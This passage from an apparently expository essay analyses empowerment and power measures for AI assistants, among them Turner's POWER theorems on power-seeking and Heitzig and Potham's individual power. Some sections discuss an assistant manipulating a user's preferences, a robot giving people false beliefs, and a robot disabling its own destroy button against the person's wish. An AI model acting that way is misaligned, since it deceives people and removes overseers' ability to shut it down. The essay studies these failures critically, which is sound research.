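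We can also calculate the weights in a count exactly. Nehring (1999) gave a simple proof of Kreps's theorem using conjugate Möbius inversion, which can recover the weights from the scores of the menus. With only tea and coffee, we can do this by hand. The weight on wanting tea specifically is the score of both drinks minus the score of coffee alone, because this is what tea adds for someone who already has coffee. Under a count, it is 2 − 1 = 1. The weight on wanting a hot drink of either kind is the score of tea plus the score of coffee, minus the score of both, which is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. So if we consider only goals that an option either meets or doesn't, a count puts equal weight on the goals that exactly one option satisfies and no weight on any broader goal. But most human goals are broad. For example, someone who wants a clean room would be happy with any of a vast number of arrangements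 of its atoms.

This derivation is exact for a count of states, but only approximate for empowerment in a noisy world. On the jolting floor, where the robot slides into the wrong row 10% of the time, it can reach each of the eight goals with probability 0.9. These probabilities add up to 7.2, but the robot's empowerment corresponds to only about 5.8 effective states. Capacity also depends on how the errors overlap, which a sum of separate probabilities leaves out.

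### Splitting a state

Equal weights are more of a problem because we have to decide how to divide the world into states. If we divide one state into many, we also give it more total weight.

Suppose a room is either clean or has ten specks of dirt on the floor, each of which can lie in one of two places. A coarse description of the room has two states, "clean" and "dirty", while a fine description has one clean state and 1,024 dirty ones. An assistant can give the room's owner either a vacuum cleaner, which lets her remove the dirt or leave it where it is, or a pair of tweezers, which lets her move each speck but not remove it.

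| | Coarse description | Fine description |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 2 states, 1 bit | 2 states, 1 bit |
| Tweezers | 1 state, 0 bits | 1,024 states, 10 bits |

An assistant that maximises her empowerment gives her the vacuum cleaner under the coarse description and the tweezers under the fine one. Her wants, her abilities and the room are the same in both cases. If she already has both tools, she can reach 1,025 states, and taking away the vacuum cleaner lowers her empowerment by only about 0.001 bits.

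In the sum over goals, a clean room has one of the two units of weight under the coarse description, but one of 1,025 under the fine description. The other 1,024 belong to imaginary people who each want a particular arrangement of dirt. Whoever chooses the description therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much a clean room matters compared with everything else.

Only differences that the agent can control have this effect. Suppose the owner has the vacuum cleaner, and a draught scatters any dirt she leaves at random over the 1,024 arrangements. She can now bring about 1,025 states, but only in the sense that each might happen. If she cleans the room half the time, the entropy of the final state is 6 bits: 1 bit for whether it is clean, and 10 bits for the arrangement in the half of cases where it isn't. But 5 of those 6 bits come from the draught, so they remain even when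 we know what she did. The mutual information between her action and the final state is therefore 1 bit, which is also her empowerment. The sum over goals agrees, because she can have a clean room with certainty and any given arrangement of dirt with a probability of 1 in 1,024, which adds up to 2.

### Who chooses the sensors?

Empowerment depends on what the agent can observe. Klyubin and colleagues define it as the capacity of a channel that ends at the agent's sensor, not at the state of the whole world, and describe it as the influence that the agent has *and can perceive*. In their box experiment, they removed the box from the agent's sensor and left the world unchanged. The agent could still push the box, but its empowerment, which had been as high as 7.79 bits near the box, was now 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

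When the box was fixed in place, removing it from the sensor made no difference to the agent's empowerment, which still dipped slightly near the box because the agent could observe its own position. Klyubin and colleagues conclude that a sensor for something that never moves is useless. In the terms of the previous examples, it adds no state the agent can choose to bring about.

They don't see this dependence as a defect. Following the psychologist James Gibson, they think an animal deals with the world in terms of what it can perceive and do, so they base the measure on an agent's sensors and actuators alone. On this view nobody has to choose a state description, because the agent's body already provides one. A frog that can't see motionless objects has a different set of states from a hawk, and there is no further question about which is correct.

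This is a good answer for animals, whose senses evolved to pick up differences that affected survival, but a poorer one for machines. If an engineer gives a robot a better camera and the robot can control the fine details that the camera reveals, its empowerment goes up even though it can't do anything new. An assistant that maximises a *person's* empowerment has a further problem, because its designer has to model what that person can perceive. She can see where each speck of dirt lies, so a model of everything she can see includes a great deal that she doesn't care about. If the designer restricts the model to what the person cares about, that is a judgement about value.

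Another way to avoid the choice is to fix a physical standard. Carter, who faced the same problem in counting a person's available actions, proposed measuring actions by their extent in space and time. Nobody can then inflate the total by redescribing one action as several. But a grid fine enough to register a speck of dirt still counts every place the speck could be, so the tweezers would still score higher than the vacuum cleaner, and the count, though objective, would have little to do with what matters to anyone.

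### Does a count contain anyone's preferences?

A defender of counting can accept all this mathematics and still deny that it reveals hidden preferences in the count. Kreps proved that certain people behave *as if* they were uncertain about their future tastes, not that they actually are. Similarly, we can rewrite a count as a sum over imaginary agents who each want a single state, but we can count without believing in those agents.

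The tastes in Kreps's theorem are not even unique. Suppose someone ranks tea and coffee together above either drink alone, and ranks the single drinks equally. This is the ranking by size, and two equally weighted goals, one for tea and one for coffee, could explain it. But it could also be that she might have either a taste that values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, or one that values tea at 0 and coffee at 1. Tea alone then scores 2 + 0, coffee alone scores 1 + 1, and both together score 2 + 1, which gives the same ranking. Since such different tastes explain the ranking equally well, it would be odd to insist that one set is really the tastes behind it.

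The weights are also ambiguous. A taste with a probability of one half and a utility of 10 contributes 5 to the total, and so does a taste with a probability of one quarter and a utility of 20. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that the existing representations in general can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. So equal weights don't necessarily mean that someone thinks all goals are equally likely.

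Economists have found ways to identify the tastes, but these need more evidence than a ranking of menus. Dekel and colleagues modeled choices between menus of lotteries instead of definite options, and showed that the set of possible future tastes is then essentially unique. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) also uses what people later pick from the menus. If a person correctly anticipates her own choices, the two kinds of evidence together determine the probability and strength of each taste.

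Their approach suggests a test for Carter's view. Suppose a woman always pays extra for restaurants with long menus, but always orders the soup. Her orders don't show the varied tastes that would explain why she pays. She may wrongly expect her tastes to vary, or she may simply like having a choice. In the second case, Kreps's formula still describes how she ranks menus, but the possibility that her tastes might change doesn't explain the ranking.

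So the as-if reply is correct about what a count *means*. Someone can give every state the same weight without taking a view on what the states are worth, just as a teacher can give one mark for each correct answer without thinking that all the questions are equally important.

Counting the states a person can reach gives the goal of reaching each state equal weight, even if nobody intended those weights. An assistant that maximises this count will trade its owner's vacuum cleaner for a pair of tweezers because she can reach more states with the tweezers, and it would make the same trade if it had been given the equal weights explicitly. The designer can change the weights by describing states more coarsely or by stating different weights openly, but either way must decide which differences in the room matter to the owner.

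## Can many possible preferences stand in for the actual one?

An assistant that swaps a person's vacuum cleaner for a pair of tweezers treats every arrangement of dirt as a goal that matters as much as a clean room. Its designer could correct this by listing the goals the person might have and how much each one counts. The assistant would then score a situation by how well she would do across all of these goals, without having to know which one she has.

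### POWER

Turner and his co-authors represent possible goals by reward functions. A probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions sets how much each of them counts. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s)$, the optimal value of the state, is the most reward that an agent with reward function $R$ could collect from there onward, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

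Suppose a visitor in a hall must enter one of three rooms and stay there for good. The reward for being in each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Whatever the rewards turn out to be, the visitor picks the best room and receives its reward at every later step, so her POWER is the average of the best of three random numbers. The chance that all three are below $x$ is $x^3$, which gives

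$$\int_0^1 (1-x^3)\,dx = \tfrac34.$$

With one room the result is 1/2, with two rooms it is 2/3, and with $k$ rooms it is $k/(k+1)$. So far POWER ranks halls as a count of rooms would, although extra rooms soon add very little. The hundredth room raises POWER by about 0.0001, because the best of 99 rooms is already close to the maximum.

POWER also has a definite value where long-run empowerment is undefined, as with the courier who spends every other day in one of two villages. If the villages and her depot have independent rewards between 0 and 1, she averages 0.67 on village days and 0.5 on depot days, and her POWER approaches 0.58 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

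A different distribution can reverse the ranking of the halls. Suppose we learn that both rooms in the two-room hall are comfortable, with rewards between 0.5 and 1. The best of two then averages 0.83, which is more than the 0.75 of the three-room hall. The ranking also reverses if rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 but the three rooms are identical and always have the same reward. Having three of them is then no better than having one, and the POWER of the three-room hall falls to 0.5. In an extreme case from Turner and his co-authors, only being switched off earns a reward, so the off state has the highest POWER.

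### What the 2021 theorems prove

If being switched off can have the highest POWER, we need another way to express the intuition that an agent has more power when it is on. Turner et al. do this by comparing many reward functions, and a small example can illustrate the idea behind their theorems.

An agent can shut down, or go along a corridor and enter room A or room B. It then stays where it is forever, and its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. Any three different rewards, say 1, 3 and 5, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them, and taking the corridor in the other four.

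The corridor is best in at least as many reward assignments as shutting down is. Each assignment in which shutting down is best can be paired with one in which the corridor is best, by swapping the rewards for shutting down and room A. The theorems extend this argument to larger environments. If relabelling the states turns everything the agent could do after one choice into part of what it could do after another, then the choice with more possibilities is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function. A parallel theorem concerns POWER and permutations of the distribution.

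For agents that maximise long-run average reward, only the possible long-run outcomes need to match, so the result covers many more environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore make it optimal not to be caught immediately.

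The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and perfectly optimal behaviour. They also need an exact match between the sets of possibilities. If the corridor floor is slippery and the agent ends up in the wrong room 1% of the time, it can still reach shutdown with certainty but can no longer be certain of reaching either room. The sets then don't match and the theorem no longer applies, although going along the corridor is still best in four of the six cases.

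Turner and his co-authors, like Thorstad, note that "most" counts every permutation equally, although some may be much more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

An optimal agent also doesn't always move towards higher POWER. The numbers in one of their counterexamples fit this journey. A very patient traveller comes to a fork. One road leads to a village, where she can settle or travel on to a junction with roads to two towns. The other road leads straight to the junction. The village gives her three places to settle and a POWER of 0.75, while the junction gives her two and a POWER of 0.67. But she should go through the village only if she would rather live there than in either town, which happens in one case out of three. Otherwise, the direct road gets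 her to the town she prefers sooner.

Optimal value also assumes that the agent knows everything it needs to know. Suppose two rooms each have an astronomical number of buttons. In the left room, half the buttons open one exit and half open another. The right room has three exits, but two of them have a single button each, and all the other buttons open the third. With the same random rewards as before, the right room has a POWER of 0.75 and the left room 0.67. An agent that learns by trying buttons will almost certainly never find the two special ones, so for that agent the right room has one usable exit, worth 0.5, and the left room is better. Turner and his co-authors therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about. This version gives more sensible results for lottery tickets and Rubik's cubes, but applying it requires modeling what the agent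 knows.

### Uncertainty that will shrink

The hackathon paper that introduced the million ways to suffer, *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*, also averages over possible goals, but treats the distribution as a forecast. Each utility function $U$ has a probability $p(U)$ of being the one that people eventually settle on. The score of a situation is then

$$\sum_U p(U) \times \big(\text{expected utility if people try to maximise } U\big).$$

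New ways to suffer add almost nothing to this score, because people are very unlikely to settle on a utility function that favours them.

Maximising this score is different from averaging the utility functions and maximising the result. Suppose a host has to serve a guest who will want either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and who finds water acceptable in either case:

| Drink served | Utility if she wants tea | Utility if she wants coffee | Average |
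|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Coffee | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Water | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A host who maximises the average utility function serves water, for a score of 6. A host who keeps both tea and coffee in the house and waits for the guest to choose scores 10. In general, if $a$ stands for what the host serves,

$$\sum_U p(U)\,\max_a U(a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_U p(U)\,U(a).$$

The left side has the form of Kreps's formula for ranking menus, with explicit probabilities for the tastes. The difference between the two sides, 4 in this case, is the value of learning what the guest wants before deciding.

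Under the hackathon paper's measure, a wide choice is valuable to the extent that somebody will know more later, while there is still time to choose. If the host has to serve the drink before learning anything more, water is the right choice and the tea and coffee are no use. Suppose instead that the guest drops a hint, which is correct with probability $r$. Serving the drink she hints at scores $10r$, so the hint is worth following only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

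The paper illustrates this with a version of Sokoban in which each box has to go to a target of the same colour, but the colour of some boxes stays hidden for the first two steps. The author trained a small agent on the puzzle, and an animation shows it waiting for the colour to appear instead of making a push it can't undo. The paper gives only this one demonstration and no success rates. The agent was also solving the puzzle for itself, because the author had no time to add a second player for it to help.

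### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham use simpler goals, each a set of states, such as all those in which the room is clean. They first proposed their measure in 2025, basing it partly on axioms and partly on what seemed convenient. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the account and derives more of the measure from stated conditions.

The calculation begins with attainment, which they define backwards from the end:

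$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils the goal } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and doesn't fulfil } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the average assumes that the person acts as she would if she wanted $g$. It also accounts for what the robot will do and how other people behave across their own possible goals. The discount factor $\gamma_h$ is slightly below 1, so a goal that takes longer to reach counts for less.

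Suppose someone in a hall wants to get to the kitchen, which is behind two doors. Each door opens with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams for good. Let $\gamma_h$ be 0.99. In the kitchen, her attainment is 1. Between the doors, it is 0.99 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.891. In the hall, it is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.891, or 0.794.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms for attainment don't fully determine this recursion, so they chose the simplest form that satisfies the axioms. They say this seemed more honest than adding axioms they would find hard to defend.

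The next step combines the attainments of all goals in the goal family into one number. The axioms narrow down the formula in stages:

| Condition | What it implies |
|---|---|
| It matters how attainable the goals are, but not which goals they are. Higher attainment always means more power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect how they compare, and an unattainable goal adds nothing. | Power is some function $F$ of a sum of terms $f(C_g)$ |
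| Making a goal less attainable and an already more attainable one correspondingly more so increases power. | $f$ curves upwards |
| If the same delay reduces every attainment in proportion, the ranking of situations stays the same. | $f(C_g)$ is proportional to $C_g^{\zeta}$, with $\zeta > 1$ |
| If someone acts in two worlds that don't affect each other, her powers in the two add up. | $F$ is a logarithm |

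Measured in bits, individual power is therefore

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The last condition requires a logarithm because attainments in separate worlds multiply. If someone has a 50% chance of getting her tea and an independent 50% chance of catching her train, she has a 25% chance of both. The sums of attainments multiply too, and only a logarithm turns a product into a sum. If she can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay, each contributes 1 to the sum, so her power is $\log_2 k$ bits. In a deterministic world with one goal for each final state, this equals her empowerment.

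The first condition in the table includes a version of Pattanaik and Xu's anonymity, applied to goals instead of options, so Sen's objection to treating dreadful options like excellent ones applies to it too. A designer can't leave dreadful states out, because Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal. But she can put a million ways to suffer into a single broad goal, which then adds at most 1 to the sum.

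### How much should reliability count?

The larger the exponent $\zeta$, the more the measure favours reliable outcomes. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while a second can choose which of two coins to toss. The four faces lead to four different outcomes, and every outcome is a possible goal. The first person can attain either of two goals with certainty, and the second can attain any of four goals with probability one half. If $\zeta$ is 1, both sums are 2 and both people have 1 bit of power. Both also have 1 bit of empowerment, because the outcome always reveals which coin the second person chose. If $\zeta$ is 2, the second person's sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so her power is 0 bits.

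Heitzig and Potham think the person with certain outcomes should score higher. But the same exponent also favours making a few goals very likely at the expense of others. Suppose an assistant can either give someone a 50% chance of getting whichever drink she wants, tea or coffee, or guarantee tea and make coffee impossible. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 0.5 for the first plan and 1 for the second, so the assistant guarantees tea. If she is equally likely to want either drink, her chance of getting what she wants is 50% under both plans, and the hackathon paper's measure would score them equally. The exponent therefore adds a preference about risk that doesn't come from anything the person wants.

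They suggest $\zeta = 2$ as a natural value, mainly because of a symmetry. If someone can choose freely among $k$ outcomes, her power is $\log_2 k$. If the same outcome always happens, it is 0. If one of the outcomes happens at random whatever she does, it is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is $-\log_2 k$ when $\zeta$ is 2. Complete control and pure chance then have opposite scores. This symmetry isn't evidence that people should trade reliability against variety at this rate. It also depends on dropping the requirement that every state belong to a goal, because with that requirement the present state always contributes 1 to the sum and power can't be negative.

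### Power and empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment when the person makes a single choice without mistakes, each possible outcome is one goal, and $\zeta$ is 1. The jolting floor is an example if we treat the choice of a route as one choice. The robot's individual power there is $\log_2 7.2$, or 2.85 bits, compared with 2.53 bits of empowerment. For larger values of $\zeta$, they prove a similar bound for a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for noise. For a series of choices they offer only a conjecture. (The chain of bounds from the goal revelation preprint has empowerment at the top because it uses a floor calculated from attainment, not individual power itself.)

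The inequality can fail when people make mistakes. If a person on the same floor misreads her map and reaches the cell she wants only half the time, her individual power with $\zeta = 1$ is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. Her empowerment is still 2.53 bits, because her skill doesn't affect it.

This difference would affect how a robot behaves. Suppose it must carry out one of two commands, and the user makes errors 10% of the time, both when giving the command and when confirming it. If the robot obeys at once, attainment is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again whenever the two answers disagree, attainment rises to 0.964, despite the delay. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay and restarts reduce attainment more than the prevented errors increase it. The robot should therefore ask once, although it would have no reason to ask if it maximised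 empowerment.

### When more options mean less power

An assistant that maximises empowerment always offers more options if it can. Under individual power, people who make mistakes can have too many.

Heitzig and Potham assume that someone faces $k$ options, exactly one of which fulfils her goal, and that she is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the right one as any particular wrong one. Her chance of success is then

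$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

Adding options increases the number of goals she might attain but reduces her chance of attaining each one. If she is 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, and $\zeta$ is 2, we get:

| Options | Chance of getting what she wants | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits | 3.32 bits |
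| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits | 6.64 bits |

Power is highest at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, which here is 19. A menu of 100 gives her less power than a menu of 10.

The result depends on the exponent as much as on the mistakes. If $\zeta$ were 1, the sum would be $20k/(k+19)$, which keeps rising towards 20, so a longer menu would always be better. If $\zeta$ were 3, the best menu would have nine or ten options. It is also doubtful that 19 options are ideal for someone who gets the wrong one almost half the time. The model treats all wrong options as equally tempting, however many there are, whereas a restaurant can sort its menu into starters and main courses. The result does show that a measure can assign value to choice without implying that more choice is always better.

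### Who chooses the goals?

All of these measures can reject the tweezers, but only if somebody specifies the goals in the right way. The table compares the two tools for a room that is either clean or has one of 1,024 arrangements of dirt:

| | Vacuum cleaner | Tweezers |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, independent reward for each state | 0.67 | 0.999 |
| POWER, one reward shared by all dirty states | 0.67 | 0.5 |
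| Individual power, one goal for each state | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| Individual power, the goals "clean" and "dirty" | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Independent rewards and a separate goal for each state favour the tweezers just as a simple count does, so they are not neutral defaults.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a goal family can distort the result, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variants than others or are much broader. They propose making every state a goal instead, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. This prevents tampering with the list, but anyone who can choose the state description can still change the weights. In 2025 they had advised against using single states as goals, because these are too specific in complex environments and such a family behaves badly when the model of the world becomes more detailed.

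They also suggest deriving the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. This would probably group all the clean rooms together, since people talk about clean rooms and not about the position of each speck. The goals would also reflect whatever is missing from or overrepresented in the models' training text.

The hackathon paper proposes letting any willing person or group submit a utility function, written as a program that estimates how good the current state of the world is. It notes that people might have reasons to lie, and recommends a wide and fairly even distribution for now. An even distribution over submissions has the same weakness as one over states, because a group could submit a thousand slightly different versions of the same utility function to gain more weight.

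An optimiser could also influence the distribution of preferences. Suppose an assistant can make only tea, and its user is equally likely to settle on tea or coffee. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the assistant's expected score is 0.5. If it persuades her that tea is better, raising the probability of tea to 0.9, its expected score rises to 0.9 without its learning to make anything else. The hackathon paper suggests limiting how fast the distribution may change, to some number of bits per year. Measured by relative entropy, the shift from 50% to 90% is 0.53 bits, so a limit of 0.1 bits per year would spread it over several years. But the limit would also apply if the user discovered for herself that she preferred tea.

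A fixed goal family removes this direct incentive, but Heitzig and Potham identify other risks. Training the robot's model of the world might produce a convenient but inaccurate goal family, or an overly optimistic picture of how well people pursue their goals. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other. If two neighbours would each clear a shared path only if they thought the other was doing so too, the robot could tell each that the other already was. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about each other and the robot's model of their behaviour. They also call for independent experts to look for failures in the whole approach, including the choice of goals. Their planned companion paper will focus on estimating the measures in large environments and testing them empirically.

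Even an honest and well-chosen goal family can lead a robot to override what someone actually wants. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. Destroying the robot is one of the person's possible goals, but it would permanently reduce her ability to attain many others, so for most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button on, unless it expects her to use it too often or thinks she depends on it too much. Disabling the destroy button protects her if she might later regret destroying the robot, but if she has thought about it carefully and wants the robot gone, it blocks her actual goal for the sake of goals she might have had.

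### Between empowering and assisting

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise, in which the robot starts out not knowing what a person wants and gradually forms beliefs about it. It would replace the plain sum over goals by a weighted one:

$$\sum_g w(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $w(g)$ is the probability that the robot currently assigns to her having the goal $g$. With equal weights, this ranks situations exactly as individual power does. With all the weight on one goal, the robot simply helps her attain it.

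Suppose a house has four locked rooms and a robot can give someone either a key to the study or a key that opens the other three. If all four rooms are equally likely to be her goal, the study key scores 0.25 and the other key 0.75. If she has been carrying books towards the study and the robot assigns an 80% probability to the study being her goal, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the robot gives her the study key.

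Because people change their minds, the robot should also become less certain as its evidence ages. Suppose that each day without new evidence, its beliefs move a tenth of the way back towards equal probabilities. After seven days it still gives the study a 51% probability, but after eight days it gives it 49% and would offer the key to the other three rooms. The rates of learning and forgetting thus determine how much the robot serves her present goal and how much it preserves her options.

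The weights would solve some of the problems with a fixed goal family. If she consistently said she wanted the robot destroyed, that goal could gain enough weight to change the robot's decision, and arrangements of dirt that nobody wants would eventually stop counting. But the robot would have to infer her goals from what she says and does, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, requires assumptions about how she makes decisions. It would also have a reason to influence her again. If it had only the key to the other three rooms, it could raise its score by convincing her that she didn't need the study.

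## How can control be combined with a known reward?

Heitzig and Potham's robot has to weigh many goals because it doesn't know which one a person has. Designers often do know the goal and have a reward function for it, but would still like the agent to keep some control over what happens next. The simplest approach is to add the two together:

$$\text{score}(s) = V(s) + w\,\mathfrak{E}(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ is its empowerment in bits, and $w$ is the amount of reward that one bit is worth.

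### What is a bit worth?

Suppose an agent can move to state A, which has a value of 1.0 and 1 bit of empowerment, or to state B, which has a value of 0.4 and 4 bits. A offers 0.6 more reward and B offers 3 more bits, so the two are equally good when a bit is worth 0.2:

| Reward per bit | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Either |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | B |

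In a deterministic world, one more bit means twice as many reachable states. At a rate of 0.2, going from two reachable states to four is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Two designers who agree on every probability and reward can still disagree about whether this is sensible, so choosing $w$ is a value judgement.

The units matter too. If control is measured in bits and $w$ is 0.25, B wins by 1.4 to 1.25. If a programmer switches to nats without changing $w$, A wins by 1.17 to 1.09. Doubling every reward also makes A win, although it would make no difference to an agent that maximised reward alone. Anyone who changes the units can avoid these mistakes by converting $w$ to match.

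The horizon is harder to deal with, because no single conversion factor works for every state. In the room of eight cells, a middle cell has 0.42 bits more empowerment than a corner at a horizon of one step, 0.49 more at two, 0.19 more at three and no advantage at four. If the corner offers 0.1 more reward and a bit is worth 0.25, the robot should choose the middle cell at horizons of one or two steps and the corner at longer ones. In a grid world from *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), the agent can reach most states from any other within 32 steps, so empowerment at that horizon is almost the same everywhere and a bonus based on it would hardly affect the agent's choices.

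Continuous movement causes another problem. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that empowerment can be infinite if an agent controls something like an arm's position with perfect precision. If there is a little noise, halving it adds about one bit of empowerment. At a rate of 0.2 per bit, each halving would count as much as 0.2 of reward, even if nobody needed the arm to be so precise.

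### How much control does a goal leave?

A designer who can't put a price on a bit may still know how well the agent has to perform. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, ask how much empowerment an agent can keep while it meets such a standard. They calculate

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid S_0=s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,A_1,\dots,A_n)\big]\ge \bar Q_s.$$

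$Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence of actions and then acts optimally. $\bar Q_s$ is the lowest average $Q$ the designer will accept in state $s$. Without this limit, the formula gives ordinary empowerment.

Suppose the robot is in cell 2, has to reach the charger in cell 8, and has a horizon of one step. Moving to cell 3 or cell 6 brings it closer. Staying put delays it by one step, and moving to cell 1 delays it by two. How much control it keeps depends on the average delay that the designer accepts:

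| Average delay accepted | Empowerment kept |
|---|---|
| None | 1 bit |
| A quarter of a step | 1.68 bits |
| Three quarters of a step | 2 bits |

If the designer accepts no delay, the robot can only choose between cells 3 and 6. If the designer allows a small delay, the robot regains most of its control because it can occasionally pick the slower moves. At three quarters of a step, it can choose equally among all four cells, so allowing a longer delay gives it no more control.

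The calculation uses a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that also favours action sequences with high expected reward, by a factor of $e^{\mu Q}$. This maximises information plus $\mu$ times expected reward, so there is again an exchange rate, $\mu$, which sets how much information a unit of reward is worth. In the example, accepting a quarter of a step corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 1. Catenacci Volpi and Polani use the same $\mu$ for every state in their experiments because they found no rule for setting minimum rewards comparable across states.

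Their first test world is a 9-by-9 grid with walls. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and the agent slips sideways on one move in five. With a horizon of two steps and $\mu$ at zero, the agent has 1.93 bits of empowerment on average. Its average regret, the reward it loses compared with the best behaviour, is 1.78. Both fall towards zero as $\mu$ rises. When $\mu$ is 128, almost every state has close to 0 bits, but four states keep about 0.4 bits because several action sequences from them are about equally good. The regret of 1.78 covers only those two steps, because the calculation assumes that the agent then takes the best route, so an agent that never headed for the goal would lose far more.

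In a larger maze, the agent keeps less control on the straight lines that lead through each room towards the goal than in the cells around them, where several routes are often about equally good. Its control on these lines shrinks as it nears the goal, because there are fewer efficient ways to get there. It also has less control next to walls, especially on the side of a room away from the goal.

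### Stopping at the tunnel

Goal-directed empowerment measures how much choice a state leaves the agent, so moving to the state where it is highest doesn't necessarily take the agent to its goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore control the agent with a separate rule that combines the reward and the information the agent can expect from the next state.

They test this rule in a world where the shortest route to the goal goes through a narrow tunnel. When $\mu$ is 0.03, the agent stops at the entrance. At 0.04 it takes one step inside and stops, and at 0.17 it goes through to the goal.

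The agent stops partly because the rule treats it as if it will behave optimally after the next few steps, so waiting seems to delay it by only about one step. When $\mu$ is 0.03, that delay counts as about 0.03 units of information, which is less than the control the agent would lose by entering the tunnel. But the agent faces the same comparison at every step, so it keeps waiting and never reaches the goal.

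Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that it can make sense for an agent not to commit fully to a goal that might change. In another world with a tunnel, they moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps and ran 10,000 simulations. The agent that took a longer, more open route did no worse than the one that took the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for taking a longer route to keep control, because the comparison leaves out journeys where the goal doesn't move and the longer route is slower.

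In a further experiment, the agent can go to either of two goals. The route to one passes through cells with a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, and the route to the other passes through cells where the agent is more likely to slip. With $\mu$ at 10.2, the agent takes the slippery route, as a reward-maximising agent would. At 6.7, it takes the route with the higher penalty. In the tunnel world, by contrast, a $\mu$ of 0.17 was enough to make the agent take the shortest route. A value of $\mu$ that works well in one world may therefore work poorly in another.

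### Paying for control at every step

The machine-learning researchers Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add control to the reward at every step. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\frac{p(a_t\mid s_{t+1},s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

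The trade-off parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight reward and control, respectively. The fraction is the probability of the action given the next state, divided by its probability before the next state is known. If an agent picks one of four doors at random and the next state shows which one it took, the fraction is 1 divided by ¼, or 4, and its logarithm is 2 bits. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state.

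Bellman's principle, the basis of most methods for calculating optimal behaviour, defines the value of a state as the highest achievable sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. Leibfried and colleagues add the control term to this sum. This is difficult because the probabilities in the term's numerator depend on the agent's policy, and the best policy depends on those probabilities. The researchers prove that every state still has a unique optimal value, and that running a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm inside each update of the values finds it.

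Several existing methods are special cases:

| Change to the objective | Result |
|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | Ordinary reward maximisation |
| $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ | One-step empowerment, added up over time |
| $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$, $\gamma\to 0$ | One-step empowerment alone |
| Replace the numerator with equal probabilities for all actions | Reward plus a bonus for random behaviour |

The last case is the basis of soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm. It rewards an agent for varying its actions even if they all have the same effect, whereas the full objective rewards variety only if it affects the next state.

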